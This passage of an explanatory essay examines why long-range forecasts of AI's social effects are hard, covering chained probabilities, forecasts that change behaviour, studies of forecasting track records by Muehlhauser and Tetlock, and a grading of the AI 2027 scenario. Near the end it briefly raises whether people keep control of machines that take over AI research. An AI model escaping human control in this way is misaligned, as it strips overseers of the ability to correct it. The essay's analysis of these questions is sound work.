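Gregory's example relies on hindsight. People remember the small, unnoticed changes that turned out to matter and forget the thousands that led to nothing, so such examples can't show how often small changes matter. He thought the social history of engineering could help people see how consequences arise unexpectedly. A planner who knew that history might ask about housing and health as well as traffic, but couldn't have used it to predict which valleys would flood.

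Gregory also pointed out that psychologists had no agreed definition of intelligence, and that the social consequences would depend heavily on what kind of intelligence the machines had. A machine that reasons well but can't do manual work would change office work long before it changed plumbing. Forecasters may therefore disagree about the consequences because they have different kinds of machine in mind.

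### One long chain or several routes

A detailed forecast usually depends on several things happening in turn. Suppose someone predicts that most people will one day live on payments funded by a tax on machines. Five conditions might be necessary:

1. Companies build machines that can do most office work.
2. The machines cost less than the workers.
3. The law lets firms use them.
4. Firms reorganise and stop hiring people for this work.
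5. Governments tax the machines and share out the money.

If a forecast depends on five conditions, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones are met, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The forecast will probably fail even though each step is likely. An error of ten percentage points per step can also change whether the forecast is likely to hold. If the true figure for each step is 90%, the chance of all five is 59%, and if it is 70%, the chance is only 17%.

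A large effect may come about in several ways. Machines could transform society by replacing workers, speeding up research, or giving one government an overwhelming military advantage. If these three routes are independent and each has a 33% chance of transforming society, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%.

| Routes, each with a 33% chance | Chance that at least one succeeds |
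|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 86% |

A person can therefore be fairly confident of a transformation while thinking that every particular story about it is probably wrong.

Real routes are seldom independent, though. Suppose all three begin with the same step, the arrival of capable machines, which has an 80% chance. Each route then has four steps of its own, with a 41% chance of completing them all. The chance that at least one route succeeds falls from 70% to about 64%, and adding more routes can't raise it above 80%. Someone who doubts the shared first step can reasonably doubt every route on the list.

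The same formula works for a risk that recurs every year. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a 1% annual chance of nuclear war. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 63.4%. People who add the yearly risks get 100%, and those who average them get 1%. According to Tetlock's group, well-replicated experiments show that people tend to underestimate how quickly risk accumulates.

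In some physical systems, better reasoning can't do much to predict the result of a long chain of events. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about the position of a pinball grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the disks. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. Such chaos limits what even an extremely intelligent machine could predict. It doesn't rule out every long-range forecast, though, since a pinball always ends up at the bottom of the table.

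### When people act on a warning

Forecasts about society, unlike weather forecasts, can change what they predict by changing what people do. In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, published in March 2020, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if there were no control measures and nobody changed their behaviour. A week later the government ordered people to stay at home. By the end of August the United Kingdom had counted about 41,500 deaths within 28 days of a positive test, and critics cited the estimate as a spectacular failure.

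The estimate assumed a condition that was never met, so the death toll can't show whether it was right. Many people would have stayed at home without an order, as the researchers knew when they called their assumption unlikely.

Damage to the ozone layer is easier to predict because chemists understand the process well. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone, and in 1987 governments signed a treaty to restrict the gases. Newman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated a world without the treaty. That world had lost about two thirds of its 1980 ozone by 2065. Nobody has a comparable model of society for checking warnings about AI.

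If developers heed Wiener's warning, build good safeguards and no catastrophe follows, some people will conclude that the danger was imaginary. But people whose warnings were false can also claim that the warning prevented the harm. That claim is only credible if somebody can point to what people did in response and explain how it worked. It can't be used to defend Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, since nobody stopped researchers from trying.

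Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. An employer who expects machines to do junior work next year may stop hiring juniors now, even if the machines turn out disappointing.

### Muehlhauser's search for a track record

We can learn how far ahead people can predict by checking old forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried this for forecasts of ten years or more, because Open Philanthropy needed to know how much to rely on them when making grants. He found a few reviews of large collections, including technology forecasts and Delphi studies, but all the reviews had serious weaknesses.

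He then commissioned a new study, Mullins (2018), which aimed to check at least 400 forecasts. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy, he looked for forecasts made between about 1965 and 2007 by people who had put real effort into them, preferably for a serious audience such as a government agency. The results were still hard to learn from, partly because the study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen.

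This led to some odd verdicts. A 1975 forecast described which antennas deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study marked it as 13 years out because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. A 1978 forecast put the share of working-age Canadian women with jobs in 1990 at 55.2%. The actual figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the study counted the forecast as a failure because the share had reached 55% in 1985.

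Many forecasts were too vague to check. A 1964 forecast was that automation would advance by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that played excellent chess. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to compare with the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. Forecasts about the social effects of AI tend to be vague, like the one from 1964.

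The forecasts Muehlhauser reviewed were hard to learn from, and imprecise wording was only one reason. Governments sometimes stop collecting the figures needed to check a forecast. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, which made their success rates hard to judge. Being right half the time is good for someone who claimed 50% confidence but bad for someone who claimed 90%. Muehlhauser usually couldn't compare the forecasts with those from a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, so he couldn't tell whether they had been difficult to make. Few forecasters had much incentive to be accurate, since often nobody planned to check. When one group did better than another, the studies weren't designed to show why.

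Muehlhauser therefore concluded that the record of long-range forecasts is too poor to show how well people make them, not that long-range forecasting is impossible.

### Forecasts over 25 years

The best evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has collected political forecasts since the 1980s. In 2015 he and Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". His own data at that point were less discouraging. According to scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces, experts' forecasts explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes when they looked one or two years ahead, and about 13% when they mostly looked three to five years ahead. Accuracy was low in both cases, but only slightly lower for the longer-range forecasts.

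By 2022, some of the 25-year forecasts could be checked. Tetlock and colleagues looked at answers from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, and answers from 1997 about which borders would change. They had picked these subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, since both change slowly, but often enough that "nothing will happen" is not always the right answer.

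Specialists in nuclear proliferation made more accurate forecasts than well-informed generalists, but specialists in borders did not. Accuracy fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage to begin with. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock's group argues that these results undercut two common generalisations, that specialists can hardly beat generalists and that accuracy always falls as forecasts look further ahead.

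The results are encouraging but fragile. Tetlock and colleagues list small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule among the study's weaknesses. They also tested how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists would have had a larger lead if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and no lead if there had been a nuclear war. So a few events that could easily have gone the other way can decide who looks like a good forecaster.

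The study probably has limited relevance to human-level machines. A forecaster in 1988 could look back on more than forty years of countries acquiring nuclear weapons or deciding not to, but no society has ever had human-level machines. The findings may apply better to conditions that affect AI and change slowly, such as how many countries can make advanced chips.

### Comparing the remaining methods

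People who want to know about the consequences still have several methods, which fail in different ways.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical analogy | How large and how fast the effects of past technologies were | Whether the new case is similar in the ways that matter | Electricity in factories |
| Economic models | What follows if certain assumptions are true | Whether they are true, or effects that nobody included | Korinek and Suh's wage collapse |
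| Scenarios | How events could fit together, and which early signs to look for | How likely the whole story is | AI 2027 |
| Expert panels | What informed people believe and how much they disagree | Whether they are right about something without precedent | The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys |

Analogies are the easiest to misuse, because people can usually find one that supports what they already believe. The history of electricity suggests that change takes decades, while Hanson's growth modes suggest that it could take weeks. Economic models make the reasons for a disagreement easier to see, because economists have to write down their assumptions. Those assumptions show why economists' growth estimates range from almost nothing to 18% a year.

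Panels can measure disagreement, but discussion doesn't necessarily reduce it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity's survival. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Participants had four months to discuss the question and incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither group changed the other's views much. More debate of the same kind would probably not settle the disagreement.

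Official reports can be just as uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets out three plausible courses for AI progress up to 2030: slowing or stopping, continuing at its current rate, or accelerating dramatically if AI starts to speed up AI research. On jobs, it describes some economists who expect new work to replace what machines take over, and others who expect large falls in employment and wages. The report presents this expert disagreement honestly, but the range is so wide that almost no outcome could prove it wrong.

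A wide range can still be useful for making decisions. Bostrom argues in *The Future of Humanity* that predictability "is a matter of degree", and that it may often be best to choose flexible plans that work under many conditions. For example, a government could train inspectors to test AI systems. They would be useful whether progress stopped or accelerated, though faster progress would require many more of them.

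### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, published by the AI Futures Project, describes events month by month and often gives numbers. A story this detailed will almost certainly get something wrong. If it made 30 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 4%. It makes more sense to grade the claims separately.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project's forecasters compared how far each quantity had moved in the first year with how far the scenario predicted it would move. If an increase predicted to take six months takes nine, for example, progress is running at 67% of the predicted pace. AI 2027 predicted a best score of 85% on a benchmark of software repairs by mid-2025, but the best published score that August was about 75%. Across all the quantities, the forecasters very roughly estimated progress at 65% of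 the predicted pace. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

Measuring how fast a scenario is coming true is more informative than judging it right or wrong, because the pace can be used to adjust the rest of the scenario. AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and had machines overtaking the best programmers 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 35 months and happen around March 2028. This calculation assumes a constant pace, but the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development.

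The forecasters graded their own work, and they could easily be generous when judging whether a description was "on schedule". Most of the claims also had no probabilities attached, so the grades can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident. The results would be more convincing if someone had also written down a simple extrapolation of existing trends in April 2025 and graded it the same way for comparison.

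The grades for 2025 mostly cover benchmarks, money and what AI products can do. The scenario's most important predictions are about what happens after machines take over AI research, including whether people keep control of them. A forecaster could get every benchmark right and still be wrong about what happens then, because it depends on decisions that governments and companies have yet to make.
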